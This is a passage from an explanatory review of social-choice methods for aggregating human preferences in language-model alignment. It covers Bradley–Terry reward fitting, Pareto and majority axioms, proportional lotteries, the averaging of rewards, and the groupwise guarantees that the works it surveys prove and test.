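Q is slightly better than P on both principles, so every vote favours Q. Yet the best fit puts a weight of about −1 on each principle and ranks Q below P. When two thirds of the votes favour R over P, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with a reward gap of about 0.7. Rewarding helpfulness alone, with a weight of 1, would make the gap 1.52, which is overconfident. The two negative weights produce gaps of about the right size for the disputed pairs, and P and Q are so similar that misranking them barely worsens the fit.

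More flexible reward models do not necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Under certain assumptions, they restore it for linear rewards by changing the data so that the compared answers differ by equal distances in uniformly random directions, but majority consistency can still fail.

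With such data, the standard fit is simply the average of everyone's scoring vectors. This follows from the Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison, which is

ln(1 + e^(−z)) = −z/2 + ln(e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2)),

where z is now the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other. The last term has the same value for z and −z, so it does not depend on which answer the annotator preferred. Averaged over all directions, it depends only on the length of the fitted vector. The −z/2 term therefore determines the direction, and on average it is lowest when the fitted vector points the same way as the average of the annotators' vectors, each scaled to length one.

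This average satisfies Pareto optimality because it ranks x above y whenever every vector does. But like any average of vectors, it can give a strongly opposed minority less than its share.

Neither Pareto optimality nor majority consistency guarantees every group a share. If 70% of people hold θ and 30% hold −θ, majority consistency requires the majority's ranking every time, which leaves the minority no share. Pareto optimality requires nothing in this case, because the two groups disagree on every pair. It is compatible with proportional shares, and the angular mean satisfies it. If a vector ranked some pair against everyone's wishes, its mirror image would be closer to every type, so the vector could not be the angular mean.

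Most work on linear rewards pursues goals other than proportional shares. Ge and colleagues designed a rule, *Leximax Copeland subject to PO*, that satisfies both axioms and therefore gives the majority all the influence when two groups have opposed preferences. An algorithm in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) violates the two axioms less often than the standard linear fit.

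Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, look at total welfare instead. They measure a rule's *distortion*, the largest factor by which the best possible total utility can exceed the total under the rule. With d features, the worst-case distortion of any rule without random choices grows at least as fast as d², while that of the best lottery grows as √d. For picking a random voter's favourite, they prove only an upper limit that grows as d³. A method can therefore give every group its share of the draws without a strong guarantee about total welfare.

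### Estimating shares without group labels

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to recover some proportionality from pooled comparisons. They group people by their favourite answer and choose answers by lottery. Exact shares are impossible, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. Here are two populations that fit:

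- A third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, A, C, and a third C, A, B.
- Two thirds rank them A, B, C, and a third C, B, A.

B is the favourite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second. Still, the comparisons set an upper limit on the share of people whose favourite is B. These people all prefer B to every other answer, so their share cannot exceed B's lowest level of support in any comparison. The algorithm computes this limit for every answer and sets the lottery's probabilities in proportion to the limits.

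| Answer | Limit | Probability | Share in first population | Share in second population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The limits add up to 4/3, so each probability is three quarters of its limit. In either population, every group's favourite therefore appears with a probability of at least three quarters of the group's share. The developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons alone. With only two answers, the limits add up to 1 and the lottery is exactly proportional, so 40% of answers in Peters's example would contain emojis.

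Kim and colleagues propose two axioms. *Population-proportional alignment* requires the probability of choosing each group's favourite to be at least some positive fraction of the group's share of the population. *Population-bounded manipulability* limits how far a group can raise its favourite's probability by lying, so that only a group containing the whole population could make its favourite certain. Under their algorithm, a group with share w can raise that probability to at most (1 + w)/2, which is 65% for a group with a 30% share.

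RLHF without a penalty fails both axioms. It picks the answer with the highest Borda score. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, 30% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A wins, but if the 45% pretend that A is their last choice, B wins outright. Under the lottery, the same misreport raises B's probability only from 36% to 45%.

The guarantee weakens when many answers have similar support. Kim and colleagues prove that with M possible answers, no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all populations, which is a tenth of its share when there are 20 answers. They also prove that no method can both satisfy population-proportional alignment and always choose an answer that beats every other by a majority. A setting in their algorithm lets developers trade one goal against the other.

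They first tested the algorithm on film recommendations, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choice was preferred to a random film 78% of the time, but some groups never got their favourite. The fully proportional lottery's choice was preferred only 60% of the time, but every group's favourite appeared at least 49% as often as the group's share required.

They then tuned a language model with three billion parameters. The baseline was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which tunes a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The win rate is how often evaluators prefer the tuned model's answers to the original model's. The minimum share is the smallest ratio of a group's probability to its population share.

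| Test | Lottery: win rate | Lottery: minimum share | DPO: win rate | DPO: minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours | 62% | 9% | 86% | 0% |
| Level of expertise | 76% | 14% | 77% | 13% |
| Style | 84% | 50% | 85% | 38% |

The improvement is clear only for style. In the colour test, at least one group still got less than a tenth of its share, and the win rate fell sharply. The evaluators were also simulated. Another language model, GPT-4.1, supplied the comparisons in the last two tests and classified the answers.

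### A proportional lottery or a proportional ranking?

When a single prompt has two answers, a lottery can be proportional, but a ranking must favor one group. Even when a ranking matches each group's preferences on a proportional share of pairs, the pairs that match the minority's may all be near the bottom. A model tuned on such a ranking without a penalty produces only the top answer, so the minority would never see an answer it prefers.

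On the other hand, an exactly proportional lottery counts only favourites. Suppose answers A, B and C are each the favourite of a third of people, and answer D is everyone's second choice. The lottery would never produce D, although two thirds of people prefer D to A, and the same is true for B and C. Kim and colleagues' algorithm gives D a 40% chance, because the pooled comparisons it uses don't rule out that D is many people's favourite.

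Lotteries also suit matters of taste better than matters of fact. If 10% of annotators prefer a wrong answer to a medical question, a proportional lottery would give that answer to one user in ten. Peters notes that human judgements reflect both objective quality and personal preference, and that it is unclear what proportionality should mean when the two are mixed.

### The case for averaging rewards

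Rankings and approvals don't show how much people care. Shirali and colleagues argue that if each type of user has a reward function that also measures how strong its preferences are, a single model should maximise the average reward across all users.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Suppose one type gives answers x and y rewards of 2 and 5, and an equally large type gives them 3 and 1. Adding 3 to both of the second type's rewards would not change any of its comparisons. But maximising either the lowest reward or the product of the rewards would select x before the change and y after it. The average favours y both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of rewards avoid this problem, and they consider equal weights the natural choice. The earlier sum of logarithms also avoids it because it uses agreement rates, which have a fixed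 zero.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) bases the same conclusion on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both choose consistently among options with uncertain outcomes, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities.

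But averaging does not give groups proportional influence. A 30% minority with opposite preferences gets nothing if everyone cares equally, and everything if its members care three times as much as the majority. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people who answer more consistently appear to care more, so a careful annotator could have more influence than a careless one with the same views.

Shirali and colleagues also prove that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Suppose one group of users strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The average reward is highest for long and short summaries, but DPO would favour medium ones because it follows the Borda count. The Borda count also depends on which answers annotators compare. In 19 Pew Research Center surveys, Shirali and colleagues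 found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions.

Knowing more about annotators helps somewhat. In a test with three simulated types, a reward model trained on anonymous comparisons ranked 89.6% of answer pairs in the same order as the average reward. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. But with more than three types, any direct method like this that reliably finds the best model must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, which again requires knowing who gave which label.

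### Letting several models vote

Peters suggests applying proportional rules while a language model generates text, which it does one *token* (usually a fragment of a word) at a time. In his proposal, several models with different instructions vote on each token. Each model approves the tokens to which it assigns a high enough probability, and sequential Phragmén picks one. For example, a committee drafting a compromise document could have one model per member, or a user could give different weights to models that favour different tools.

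Voting on single tokens could produce incoherent text, because other models can outvote a low-weight model in the middle of its sentence. If the models voted on whole sentences instead, they would rarely propose the same one, even when their proposals meant the same thing. Peters also worries that a model might stop voting for what its instructions require. For example, a model instructed to use emojis might stop voting for them after hundreds of words without any, because they would seem out of place. Running n models also takes at least n times as much compute as running one.

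Another difficulty with Peters's plan to let emojis win 40% of prompts in RLHF is that, as he warns, proportionality might be lost when the developer fits the reward model. This could easily happen in his own example. If nothing about the prompts predicts which side won, the developer would be fitting the reward model to the same 60–40 split as with the original pooled comparisons.

Another option is to give different users different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, assume that a user's account reveals which of several listed groups they belong to. Their algorithm keeps a lottery over answers for each group, combines the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after one comparison from that user. With enough data, no group would, on average, much prefer any fixed lottery to the answers its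 members receive. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the best fixed lottery gave the worst-off group 1.08 times the welfare it got from the algorithm. The ratio was 1.28 for a method that served everyone the same lottery.

This avoids many conflicts when an answer affects only the person who asked. It can't settle which pantry gets a donation, and a group that nobody lists has no guarantee of its own. Halpern and colleagues, who propose keeping several reward functions as a jury, acknowledge that their method needs complete rankings, while annotators often provide only a few comparisons.

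None of these works reports a deployed language model with a proportional guarantee. Peters was still calling for prototypes in 2024. Kim and colleagues describe their experiments as initial evidence and say that accurately measuring the proportionality of a language model's answers remains an open problem.
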